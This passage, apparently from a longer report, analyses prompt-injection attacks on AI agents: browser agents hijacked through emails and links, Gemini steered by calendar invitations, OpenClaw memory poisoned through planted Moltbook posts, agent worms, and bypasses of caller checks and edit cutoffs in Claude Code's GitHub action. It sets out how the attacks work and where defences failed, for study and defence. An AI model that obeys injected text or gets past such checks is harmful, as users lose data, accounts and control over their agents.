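A browser agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. It often works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shops and company services. A stranger who hijacks the agent can therefore use those accounts without stealing a password.

Zenity calls its attacks on these products PleaseFix. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) covers the first disclosure, in March, which included attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. An attacker could use them to steal local files or take over a password manager.

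In August 2026, Zenity presented a larger set of findings at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the affected products as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covers Claude and Atlas in more detail. The researchers delivered the hostile text through emails and posts on X, and used it for phishing, account takeovers and unauthorised purchases on Amazon.

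Asking the user for permission did not reliably prevent these attacks. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity defeated a Claude mode that asks before acting. An approval request shows the agent's proposed action, but the user may not know that a stranger's text suggested it.

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek writes that both products remained unpatched at publication. OpenAI was about to close Atlas, on 9 August, without showing how it would have fixed the product. In response to Zenity's 2025 findings, OpenAI and Microsoft patched some of the products involved, but several other vendors declined to do so and described the behaviour as intended.

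Stav Cohen, a research leader at Zenity, advises users to assume that someone will hijack the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need. He recommends against signing in to a main mailbox with an AI browser, but reading that mailbox is one reason people want such an agent.

Some descriptions of the findings overstate the harm. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm" to users. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, however, notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

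### Links that submit a prompt

In October 2025, the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on Comet that it called CometJacking. When the victim clicked a link that contained a prompt, Comet's assistant immediately began to act on the prompt. The assistant collected data from the victim's Gmail and calendar and sent it to a server the attacker controlled. The Microsoft Copilot flaw that Varonis found also let a link submit a prompt.

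These links work like the forged bank transfer. The assistant's server receives a request from the user's own browser and account, but neither shows who wrote the prompt.

An attacker can do more with a forged prompt than with a forged bank transfer. The bank's form allows only transfers, and the attacker usually can't read the bank's response. A forged prompt lets the attacker request anything the assistant can do, including sending the results elsewhere.

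Rejecting requests from other sites, a common defence against forgery, would also block legitimate links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. A confirmation step is less restrictive because the link can still fill in the prompt box, but nothing runs until the user presses enter.

This separates opening a page from starting an agent and gives the user a chance to see what the run is for. It works only if the user reads the prompt. Someone who clicked a button for a summary may approve a long prompt without noticing an added instruction like those Microsoft found in business links.

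The confirmation must also show everything in the link that affects the run. In CometJacking, a setting separate from the prompt's wording made the assistant look in the user's connected data instead of searching the web. A confirmation box that showed only the wording would have left out this setting, which was more important. A developer could also block any run started by an outside link from accessing mail, calendar and saved memories until the user specifically allows it.

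Asking the employee to confirm the prompt would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the employee did write the question. An approval step would have to come later, when information is about to leave the company. But Copilot's answer sent the information out by loading an image, which most users would not recognise as something that needed their approval.

### Chosen targets and patched versions

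Most of these demonstrations have the same limits as those on code repositories, because security companies chose the targets and published their successes. Ravia's report on EchoLeak, for example, ends by recommending Aim Labs' own safeguards. But Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws in Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is strong independent evidence that both were real.

Finding five vulnerable browser agents shows that the problem is not limited to one vendor, but it doesn't establish how often an attack on any of them succeeds. Wu and colleagues report every trial in their controlled experiment, including the failures, so their success rates are more informative. Those rates still depend on attack messages the researchers designed, and a typical criminal might succeed less often.

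Most of the attacks on Microsoft's products no longer work in the form described, but that is little evidence that new versions would fail. Microsoft could close the route EchoLeak used to send data out without making Copilot any better at ignoring instructions in an email.

### The label "zero-click"

In phone security, a zero-click attack is usually one that succeeds when a message arrives, without any action by the phone's owner. Writers on AI agents use the term more loosely. Security Arsenal's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude and ChatGPT Atlas* (2026) applies it to attacks that need nothing "beyond the AI agent doing its job", such as reading an email or summarising a web page, though someone normally has to ask the agent to do these things.

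Checkmarx, a software security company, calls EchoLeak "a true zero-click attack" because the victim only asked a question and never clicked on anything. This is correct about clicks, but The Hacker News' headline, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, overstates the case because asking Copilot a question is user interaction. An earlier version of EchoLeak needed a click as well as a question, because it put a link in Copilot's answer instead of an image.

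The cases look quite different when sorted by what a person must do after the attacker has sent or planted the text.

| Case | What a person must do | Was any human act needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's customer-service agent | Nothing | No |
| Email agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* | Ask the agent to deal with recent mail | Yes, but not one that would seem risky |
| EchoLeak, final version | Ask Copilot about a common office topic | Yes, but not one that would seem risky |
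| Agentforce sales form | Ask the agent to review an enquiry | Yes, but not one that would seem risky |
| Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas | Ask the agent to read mail, a page or a feed | Yes, but not one that would seem risky |
| Links to Comet and Copilot | Click a link | Yes, and a careful user might hesitate |

Only the customer-service agent is strictly a zero-click case. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes Zenity's whole 2025 collection as needing "little or no user interaction", which does not distinguish runs that an outsider can start from runs that need the user.

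A caller check could therefore have helped in the customer-service case but not against EchoLeak, where an authorised employee started the run. Security training would not have helped either, because the employee was using the assistant as the company intended, to ask a work question.

The category can also change while the product stays the same. If the user of a mail or browser agent puts the same request on a timer, the run that reads the stranger's message starts without anyone asking for it. The attacker still can't choose when the run starts, but no longer has to wait for a person to act.

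## Experiments on delayed and repeated runs

In most of the attacks on mail and browser assistants, the agent read the stranger's text and did the harm in the same run. But an agent can read the text in one run and act on it in a later one, which somebody else starts for an unrelated reason. That person doesn't know that a stranger has already decided part of what the agent will do.

The text can pass from one run to the next through the conversation itself, the agent's saved memory, a file or web page that the agent checks on a timer, or another agent's output.

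### Instructions that wait for the user's next message

Each message to a chat assistant starts a new run, and the harness puts the earlier conversation back into the prompt, so a stranger's text that entered in one run is still there in the next.

An early safeguard in Google's assistant Gemini did not account for delayed instructions. In late 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that Gemini would not open the user's mail or documents in the turn in which it read outside text, though it would still search for flights and hotels. His blog post, Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*, describes a test in which an email contained a task for Gemini to do later. When the user asked about the email, no private document appeared. When the user asked the next question, Gemini searched the user's files and copied a document into the chat.

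The document reached only the user's screen, because Google had already closed the known way of sending data out. Techzine reports that Google then took no further steps against delayed tool use itself. Rehberger warned that the technique would do much more damage if Gemini gained tools that could change things.

### The calendar invitations

By early 2025, Gemini had tools that could control home devices and join video calls. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent a test user a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it. In separate tests, the thanks caused Gemini to open the windows of the user's apartment, switch on the boiler, or join a Zoom call that showed the user on camera.

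Google had tried to keep Gemini's parts separate. A central model plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, home devices and so on. Only the central model can start these agents, and each agent keeps its working context private. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the central model, so the stranger's text reached the model that can start all the other agents.

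The paper rates 14 scenarios by combining the worst damage each could do with how easy it would be to attempt.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
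| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the risks high or above, but 10 of 14 is 71%. The figures agree if the Zoom attack is counted twice, making it 11 of 15, since the researchers ran it through both an invitation and an email.

Almost every scenario scores "very likely", because the attacker needs only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. These scores reflect how little effort an attack takes, and the paper does not report how often attempts succeed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the planted text does not always take effect when the user asks about the calendar. The invitation also has to get into the calendar, and some users accept invitations only from people they know.

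The researchers did not run all 14 scenarios either. They infer from their other results that phishing and the worm are possible, and they cite Rehberger for disinformation. They therefore describe one of the four attacks rated critical without having run it.

Google received the findings in February 2025. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with variations and reported that the defences worked. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own accounts.

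The confirmations are the most relevant change, because they apply whenever the action happens, not just in the turn when Gemini read the invitation. They should also work better here than in many other cases, because a user who has just said thank you is likely to be suspicious when Gemini asks for permission to open a window.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences would leave no scenario above medium risk. They based this estimate on rescoring the scenarios, not on repeating the attacks.

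### Memory as a stored trigger

Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to the prompt in later sessions. If a stranger's text gets into these notes, the user reactivates it each time they start a new session.

Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes an attack that combines the two carriers. Rehberger had Gemini summarise a document containing planted instructions. After he gave an ordinary reply to a follow-up question, Gemini saved false facts about him, which it later repeated. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini shows a notice when it saves something, so an attentive user could find the entry and delete it.

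That test shows that a stranger can write to the memory, but not how often it would happen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, which can run on a timer to check mail, news or websites for its user.

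The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and planted posts containing false claims. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, and others cited an academic paper that does not exist. The posts appeared to come from moderators, and every comment agreed with the claims.

In each trial, the agent read the post during a timed wake-up. It then did unrelated work for its user, who in most trials asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers then ended the session and gave the agent a task in a new one. The false claim mattered for this task, but the researchers didn't mention the site.

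The tests used five versions of the agent with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and nine scenarios, so each percentage below probably comes from 45 trials. In the last two columns, the planted post was one of 20, and the rest were harmless.

| What the user asked | Claim saved | Claim affected a later session | Claim saved, 1 post in 20 | Claim affected a later session, 1 post in 20 |
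|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| A request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The values in the columns for one post in 20, which is closer to normal use, are much lower. The dip in the fourth row of those columns is a difference of only two trials. Letting the agent search the web during the later task reduced the highest effect from 76% to 42%.

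The zeros in the first row may not hold in long sessions, because OpenClaw can also, depending on its settings, save material without being asked before it shortens a long conversation.

The planted posts made claims rather than giving the agent orders, so these rates may not apply to hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible claim arouses less suspicion than an order. A claim also gives the stranger less control. In the software scenarios, the stranger influenced a recommendation, but the user still had to decide whether to install the flawed version. An agent with permission to install software could have installed it without asking.

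### Timed wake-ups and instructions that others can change

OpenClaw calls its timed wake-ups heartbeats. According to the documentation for the version current in April 2026, they run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. At each heartbeat, the harness sends the model a message telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. The message arrives as a user message in the user's main conversation, but the chat window hides it.

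The file is an ordinary one in the agent's workspace, and the agent can edit it if asked. The owner's timer starts a run every half hour, but anyone who can get text into the file decides what the agent will do in each run.

Because the wake-ups share the user's conversation, a stranger's text can affect the user's next request even if nobody saves anything. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the user gave the agent a task immediately after such a wake-up. The false claim misled the agent in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for a sceptical personality to 61% for a bold one. One dissenting comment under the post reduced the effect sharply, more than removing the moderator's name did. This favours attackers, because they can easily create several accounts that agree with one another.

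These tests used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A later update removed uneventful wake-ups from the stored conversation. OpenClaw could also run each wake-up in a separate conversation, but this option was off by default, and the documentation recommended it mainly to save money. With it on, the agent could still write what it had read into its memory files.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer design in which the agent no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it wakes. Each scheduled check is a separate job with its own prompt and private notes. A new installation still checks every 30 minutes in the main conversation. The agent can update a job's notes during a run, and the next run reads them, so a stranger who steers one run could in principle leave instructions for the next.

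Moltbook users deliberately let someone else write instructions for their agents. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) quotes the site's installation file, which had instructions for agents to add a recurring task to their heartbeat. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a page from Moltbook's site and follow it. The site listed almost 33,000 agents at the time. Willison pointed out that the site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could change that page. An agent's owner accepted the arrangement once and would probably never look at later versions of the page.

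*Form Without Function* (2026) examined what happened when Moltbook changed its instructions to agents. It reviewed 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files from late January to early March 2026 and found six changes that it could compare with the agents' activity. One change, on 5 February, told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. A complete redesign followed around 1 March, and the number of posts fell by 48%.

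These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly, so other events could explain part of the fall. On 25 February, for example, the site began testing whether accounts belonged to AI and relaxed its rules on following others, and posts rose by 160%. The figure for the redesign also includes only the four days after it. Even so, the instructions probably had some effect, since the agents used the site by following them.

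Ordinary participants could influence the agents' next runs too. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on the live site, woke them every 20 minutes, and had them all follow one shared file. Each agent ran about 400 times in a week. Its first task in each run was to check its notifications and reply to comments on its posts, so anyone who commented supplied text for the next run.

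### One agent's output as another's trigger

Most commenters on Moltbook are agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input, though a timer still decides when the second agent reads it. In other systems, the output itself starts the next run. OpenClaw can wake the main agent as soon as a background task finishes, and the labelling agent in the invented example started a second workflow by attaching the label "urgent".

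The best-known early experiment on this is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published in 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm. For this laboratory demonstration, they built email assistants that stored incoming messages and searched them when drafting replies. A hostile message made an assistant copy it into a reply, which delivered it to the next person's assistant. The copies could also carry spam or private data.

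*Invitation Is All You Need!* describes a different kind of worm, which nobody ran. The victim's assistant would send stolen contacts to the attacker's server, and the server would then write to those people itself.

In later work on larger groups of agents, Manik and Wang, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that 18.4% of posts on Moltbook contained language urging some action. Other agents were more likely to answer such posts by enforcing the site's norms. These replies may restrain some agents, but agents that only read can still see the original post.

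Hostile text eventually stops spreading if each affected agent reaches, on average, fewer than one new agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, shows that this average can mislead an owner who calculates it separately for each kind of agent.

Suppose each affected mail agent passes the text to 0.5 other mail agents and 1.2 coding agents. Each affected coding agent passes it to 0.5 other coding agents and 0.3 mail agents. Among mail agents alone, or coding agents alone, the text would die out. Together, each generation is eventually larger than the last by a factor of

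0.5 + √(1.2 × 0.3) = 1.1

Matsuoka's own example, also with assumed numbers, gives a factor of 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside content and limiting what they store reduce it to 0.381. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real group of agents, so the example shows only that an owner has to count the links between different kinds of agent.

### The "Order 66" scenario

Matsuoka's paper combines several of these routes into one scenario, named after an order in the *Star Wars* films that turns a trusted army against the people it protects. Many agents in a company share a memory record or an add-on that contains a dormant rule. Months later, an email with the right content activates the rule. Agents with enough access then delete files and backups, and the others may pass the rule on.

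The person who sends the email may not have planted the rule and might not know about it. Deleting the email would leave the rule in memory, and replacing the model would leave it in the add-on.

Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts, and some of those parts have occurred in real incidents, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence in material reviewed up to 5 August 2026. He grades the evidence for each step and treats a chain of laboratory results as a constructed scenario until someone observes the whole chain. The paper helps identify which defences would break the chain, but it does not establish how likely such an event is.

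### Evidence from outside laboratories

The routes differ in how far anyone has seen them in ordinary use.

| What carries the text | What starts the later run | Strongest evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | An ordinary message from the user | Researchers' tests on Gemini, using their own accounts |
| Saved memory | Any later request from the user | Links from 31 businesses that tried to make assistants remember them |
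| A file or site read on a timer | The owner's timer | Moltbook's changes to the instructions its agents followed |
| Another agent's output | An agent or account that the system trusts | Routine chains of agents, such as those in Microsoft's .NET project |

Only the memory row, which comes from Microsoft's review of links in email, shows real attempts by outsiders to influence other people's agents. The Moltbook and .NET cases are normal operation, so they show that the route exists in real systems but not that anyone has attacked through it. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, rates delayed instructions in a conversation as "demonstrated" and cites Rehberger's exercise as the case. The evidence for hostile text spreading between agents comes mainly from laboratories.

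### Why a caller check passes all four

A caller check tests who caused the current run. In each of these routes, that party is authorised. The user said thank you or set a new task, the owner set the timer, and the other agent has permission to post.

The labelling agent can illustrate this if its maintainers give it a memory. On Monday, a maintainer calls it on a stranger's issue, and it saves a sentence from that issue. On Thursday, she calls it on an issue she wrote herself. Her comment satisfies all three guards, so the path condition E ∧ P ∧ W is true.

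Nothing in Thursday's event comes from an outsider, so even a check that also examined the issue's author would let the run start. The prompt, however, now contains the standing instruction, the maintainer's comment, her issue and the saved sentence:

trust(run) = min(2, 2, 2, 0) = 0

The maintainer has done nothing unusual, so blocking her would be the wrong response. On Thursday, the system would need a record that the saved sentence came from a stranger. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw does not reliably record the source of what it saves, so the sentence may look like the agent's own knowledge.

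## Checks on who may start an agent, and how they failed

A caller check is meant to stop people without authority from starting a run. It cannot detect text that an earlier run left behind. Some agents appear to have such a check but only require a particular phrase, which anyone can say or type.

### Wake words and trigger phrases

Voice assistants had this problem first. In April 2017, Burger King aired a television advertisement in which an actor spoke the wake phrase for Google's assistant and asked about the Whopper burger. Google Home speakers in viewers' houses picked up the question and began reading out the burger's Wikipedia article. Burger King had started these runs, and the text came from an article that anyone could edit, as pranksters soon did. The speakers' owners had chosen neither the start nor the text. Within hours, Google made its speakers ignore the advertisement.

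Smart speakers also wake up by accident. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr and colleagues played television shows, news and other recordings to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds other than the wake word that woke a speaker.

A manufacturer can reduce accidental activations by requiring a closer match to the phrase, but this would not have stopped the advertisement, which used the correct phrase. Written triggers have the same limit. Anthropic's GitHub action responds to "@claude" only as a complete word, so a mention of "@claude-bot" does not start it. This rule and GitHub's first-word rule for commands prevent accidents, but they don't stop a stranger from typing the right word.

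### Who may start Claude Code and Codex on GitHub

Anthropic's official guide, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, describes two modes. In interactive mode, the agent waits for someone to mention it in an issue, a comment or a review. In automation mode, the owner writes a prompt in advance and chooses which events start a run, and nobody has to mention the agent.

Both modes run two checks before the model starts, and the run fails if either rejects the caller. On issue and pull request events, the first check requires the person who caused the event to have write access to the repository. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends write access for people who actively push code to a project. A lower role, triage, lets someone manage issues and pull requests but not change the code. The second check applies to every event and rejects bots unless the owner has listed them.

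Let H mean that the account behind the event belongs to a person or to a listed bot. With E, P and W as before (the event, the phrase and write access), the default path conditions are:

- Interactive mode: E ∧ P ∧ W ∧ H
- Automation mode, on an issue or pull request: E ∧ W ∧ H
- Automation mode, on a timer: E ∧ H

In the first condition, the phrase adds no protection against strangers because W already excludes them, so its absence from the second does not weaken security. The third condition omits W because a timer event has no author. H still applies, since GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a user, usually the one who last changed its schedule. If that user is a bot, the run fails until the owner lists the bot.

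Owners can relax each check separately. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets named people without write access start the agent, or anyone at all if its value is an asterisk. It works only if the owner also supplies a GitHub token for the run. The `allowed_bots` setting lets bots start the agent.

By default, the *Codex GitHub Action* for OpenAI's coding agent also limits use to people with write access, and owners can list extra accounts they trust. According to its README, a single setting, off by default, lets bots bypass the write-access check. OpenAI advises owners to choose trusted events or require explicit approval, and to look for hidden text before passing an issue or pull request to the model. If an owner lets anyone run the action, strangers can also use the project's paid OpenAI account for their own questions by opening unrelated issues.

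All these checks test the account that caused the event, not the one that wrote the text. W is therefore true when a maintainer labels a stranger's issue. Her label is sound approval if she has read the issue, but the check can't establish whether she has.

### Limits on whose text the agent sees

Some products also filter what the agent reads by who wrote it. GitHub says that only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot's cloud agent, which works on the repository and proposes changes, and that the agent never receives comments from anyone else. So a stranger can't add an instruction to a discussion and wait for a maintainer to start the agent.

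That rule covers comments, but a maintainer can still assign Copilot an issue that a stranger wrote. GitHub acknowledges that such an issue may contain hidden messages. Before passing the issue to the agent, it removes hidden characters and text that the page would not display. This addresses the kind of invisible text that Guan used against Copilot. Visible instructions still reach the agent, so the maintainer has to notice them.

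GitHub's automations can also start Copilot on a timer or in response to events. By default, they ignore events caused by people without write access. An owner can turn this protection off, but GitHub warns that untrusted text may then become part of the prompt.

GitHub's separate format for agentic workflows lets users with the admin, maintainer or write role start a run by default, according to Libre-Chip's *github agentic workflows*, a copy of the format's instruction file from early 2026. Listed bots may start one whatever their role. GitHub's official documentation adds that pull requests from forks don't start a run unless the owner permits those forks.

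The same format can also filter what the agent reads once a run has started. Each item on GitHub gets one of four integrity levels (merged, approved, unapproved or none), and the owner sets the minimum level the agent may see. The default minimum is "approved" on public repositories and "none" on private ones. Owners can also name trusted users, whose content counts as approved, and blocked users, whose content the agent never gets. This scheme is close to Biba's strict integrity model.

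*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that the filter applies to both tools an agent can use to fetch content from GitHub. A workflow can also put the text of the triggering comment directly into the prompt, as some of GitHub's examples do. For that text, the caller check matters more than a filter on what the agent fetches.

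| Agent | Who can start a run by default | Outside text that may still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's GitHub action | People with write access; the owner's timer | A stranger's issue, if a maintainer calls Claude on it |
| Codex's GitHub action | People with write access | Anything outside that the workflow puts in the prompt |
| Copilot's cloud agent | People with write access | A stranger's issue, if a maintainer assigns it |
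| Copilot automations | People with write access; the owner's timer | Outside text that the automation's tools fetch |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | Admins, maintainers and people with write access | On private repositories, content of any integrity level |

These defaults are stricter than most of the market's, since Wang and colleagues found that few published actions offer a caller check at all.

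### Personal agents and chat messages

An agent that answers chat messages can't rely on GitHub to check who is writing to it, so it needs its own list of permitted senders. OpenClaw's documentation in early 2026 described a procedure called pairing, the default for private messages. When an unknown account wrote to the agent, OpenClaw replied with a short code and did not pass the message to the model. If the owner approved the code, OpenClaw added the account to the list. To admit everyone, the owner had to change the policy and add an asterisk to the list.

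In group chats, OpenClaw by default answered only when somebody mentioned the agent. The mention worked like a wake word, and a separate list set which groups and senders could use it.

Anthropic took a similar approach with channels, a feature released as a preview in March 2026 that pushes chat messages into a running Claude Code session. The software drops messages from anyone who is not on the owner's list. Anthropic told developers of new channels to check the sender's identity, not the chat room's. Checking only the room would let any member of a permitted group instruct the agent.

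Pairing shows only that the owner once accepted an account. Someone else may control the account now, and the sender may not have written the message. If a friend on the list forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's text passes the check and reaches the agent.

### Checks that owners left open

The simplest failure occurs when the owner switches the check off, as Cline's maintainers did. Some owners copied that choice from Anthropic. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's official example workflow for sorting issues let any GitHub user start it. According to a comment in the file, the setting was needed so that people without write access could open issues. RyotaK found the same setting in Anthropic's own repository for Claude Code.

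Anthropic's security documentation already marked this option as risky and reserved it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as issue labelling. RyotaK disputes even that example. Permission to write to issues also lets someone edit or delete other people's issues. The run needs a key for Anthropic's model service, and that key is worth stealing. The action also published a summary of each run on a page that anyone could read, so a hijacked agent could disclose secrets there without any special tool.

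In response, Anthropic switched the summary off by default, limited the arguments one of the agent's commands accepts, and removed credentials from the environment of programs the agent starts. These changes reduce what a stranger can get from a run, but strangers can still start one because the owner of a public issue-sorting agent wants them to be able to.

RyotaK reported the example on 17 January 2026, a month before the unauthorised Cline release. His timeline lists that release as exploitation of a similar misconfiguration. Khan is more careful about whether the intruder came in through the agent.

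This failure is at least easy to find, since it is one line in a public file. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, part of a tool that scans workflow files for mistakes, rates the asterisk as high severity. A scanner can flag the line but can't determine whether the project has a good reason for it.

### Trusting bots as a class

RyotaK also found a way past the write-access check in workflows whose owners had left it on. The code checked a person's permissions on the repository, but it let through any account whose name ended in the suffix GitHub gives to apps, which are programs with their own GitHub identities. The developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrators would have installed any app that acted there.

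On a public repository, that assumption is false. Anyone can create an app and install it on their own repository. The app can then open an issue in any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. The check would therefore have accepted a stranger's app, although it would have rejected the stranger's personal account.

In terms of the path condition, the code had replaced W with "W or the caller is an app". A stranger can make the second half true for free, so the guard no longer excluded anyone who knew about the exception for apps.

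Interactive mode also checked that the caller was a person, which blocked this route, but automation mode lacked that check. Anthropic used automation mode to sort issues in the Claude Code repository and had a similar workflow in the action's own repository. RyotaK argues that a stranger could have hijacked the agent in the action's repository, obtained a token with write access and changed the action's code, which other projects would then have run. He shows a test commit that he made using the flaw but does not report altering the action for its users. The claim that an attacker could have compromised every dependent repository is about what was possible, and nobody is known to have done it.

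Anthropic received the report on 12 January 2026 and fixed the bypass four days later. It later rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 and paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for further bypasses. The fix made automation mode check that a person had triggered the run, as interactive mode already did. Anthropic's code and current documentation both describe this check as a way to stop bots from triggering Claude in a loop. It now also keeps out strangers' apps, but a developer who knew only the stated purpose might remove it from a workflow that can't loop. Setting the list of permitted bots to an asterisk undoes the fix, because that list doesn't require an app to be installed on the repository either.

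Trusting a class of people can also fail. GitHub lets a project require approval only for a person's first contribution, after which that person's pull requests run workflows without approval. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, points out that an attacker can earn this status by fixing a typo. It recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. Each contribution then needs its own approval, so a harmless first change gives its author no advantage with the next one.

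### Text that changes after the check

A check on the right person can also fail if the text changes after the check but before the agent reads it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In an operating system, for example, a program may confirm that a user is allowed to open a file and then open it a moment later. If the user swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

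An agent run has a similar gap between the check and the reading of the text. After GitHub registers an event and ordinary code checks who caused it, a machine has to start up before the harness collects the issue and its comments. That may take seconds or minutes, during which anyone who can edit the discussion can change what the agent will read. Khan's method against Copilot relied on this gap, with an outsider replacing an issue's text after a maintainer had assigned the issue.

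RyotaK describes a more elaborate version that uses two agents in the same repository. The first is the issue-sorting agent, which anyone can start, and the second answers only people with write access. A stranger hijacks the first agent and obtains its token, which can edit any issue. The stranger then waits until a trusted person opens an issue that mentions Claude, and changes the text before the second agent reads it. The second agent's caller check succeeds because a trusted person did open the issue. The attack doesn't require a faulty caller check in either workflow, since the first admits strangers on purpose and the second correctly excludes them.

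Anthropic's remedy was a cutoff. The action now ignores issues and comments that somebody edited after the event that triggered the run. If T is the time of that event, the rule for a piece of text c is:

include c only if c was created and last edited no later than T

The rule depends on getting T from the right event.

### The event mismatch in Claude Code Action v1.0.185

In August 2026, CodeAnt AI, a company that sells security testing, found that Claude Code Action sometimes used the wrong event. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes the flaw in version 1.0.185, where it affected workflows that start when someone applies a particular label.

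The write-access check used the original notification from GitHub, which names the person who applied the label. But to find T, the action downloaded the issue's history and used the newest event in which anyone had applied a label with that name. It did not check that this was the event in the notification, or that the same person had applied the label.

Someone with the triage role can apply labels and post comments but cannot start a run, because the write-access check rejects them. They could still move T. Jha's test used the following sequence.

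| Time | What happens | Cutoff that should apply | Cutoff in v1.0.185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already holds a maintainer's task | None yet | None yet |
| 10:01 | A maintainer applies the label, and the write-access check passes | 10:01 | 10:01 |
| 10:02 | A triage collaborator posts a comment | 10:01 | 10:01 |
| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again | 10:01 | 10:03 |
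| Later | The maintainer's run collects its text | Comment left out | Comment included |

The action in effect computed T as the later of 10:01 and 10:03, so the comment from 10:02 counted as older than the trigger. It entered the prompt of a run that could edit files, commit them and push them to the repository. The check rejected the event caused by the collaborator's own labelling, but the damage came through the maintainer's run, which had already passed the check.

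Jha tested this in two stages. The first used the action's unmodified code with prepared responses in place of GitHub's. The comment entered the final prompt when the collaborator reapplied the same label, but not when the collaborator applied a different one. Reapplying the same label also failed to add the comment once the code required the event to come from the original caller. Three repetitions gave the same results.

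The second stage checked whether the comment could affect the repository. The maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file and push it, and the collaborator's comment supplied such a value. Whenever the comment reached the agent, the pushed file contained that value; otherwise, no file appeared. A local stand-in handled the model's traffic, so these runs show that the comment's content could reach the repository, but not how a live model would behave. Still, a model trained to resist injected orders would have had little reason to refuse, because the comment contained no instruction to disobey anyone and the agent only had to do what the maintainer had asked.

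Jha insists that this was not ordinary prompt injection. The distinction is fair but easy to overrate, because the same collaborator could have posted the same comment at 10:00, before the maintainer applied the label, and the rules would have allowed it into the prompt. The flaw also let the collaborator post it after the maintainer had looked. That is a serious loss for a maintainer who reads the whole discussion before labelling, but it changes almost nothing for one who labels without reading.

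The attack also worked only under narrow conditions. The project had to have a label trigger, a token that could write to the repository, and a task whose result depended on the comments. The attacker had to be someone the project had given the triage role, and act before the run collected its text. Anthropic confirmed the finding on 13 August 2026 and rated it 7.5 out of 10. As of 24 August, CodeAnt knew of no confirmed fixed version. In the meantime, it advised owners to restrict who can apply the trigger label and to have someone review the output of any label-triggered run before other workflows use it.

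### Freezing the text at approval

The general remedy is to give the agent only the text as it stood when it was approved. Developers can do this in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

The most direct way is to use the copy of the text that GitHub sends with the event, which nobody can change afterwards. But this copy usually contains only the item that caused the event, so an agent that needs the rest of the discussion has to fetch it separately and again needs a cutoff.

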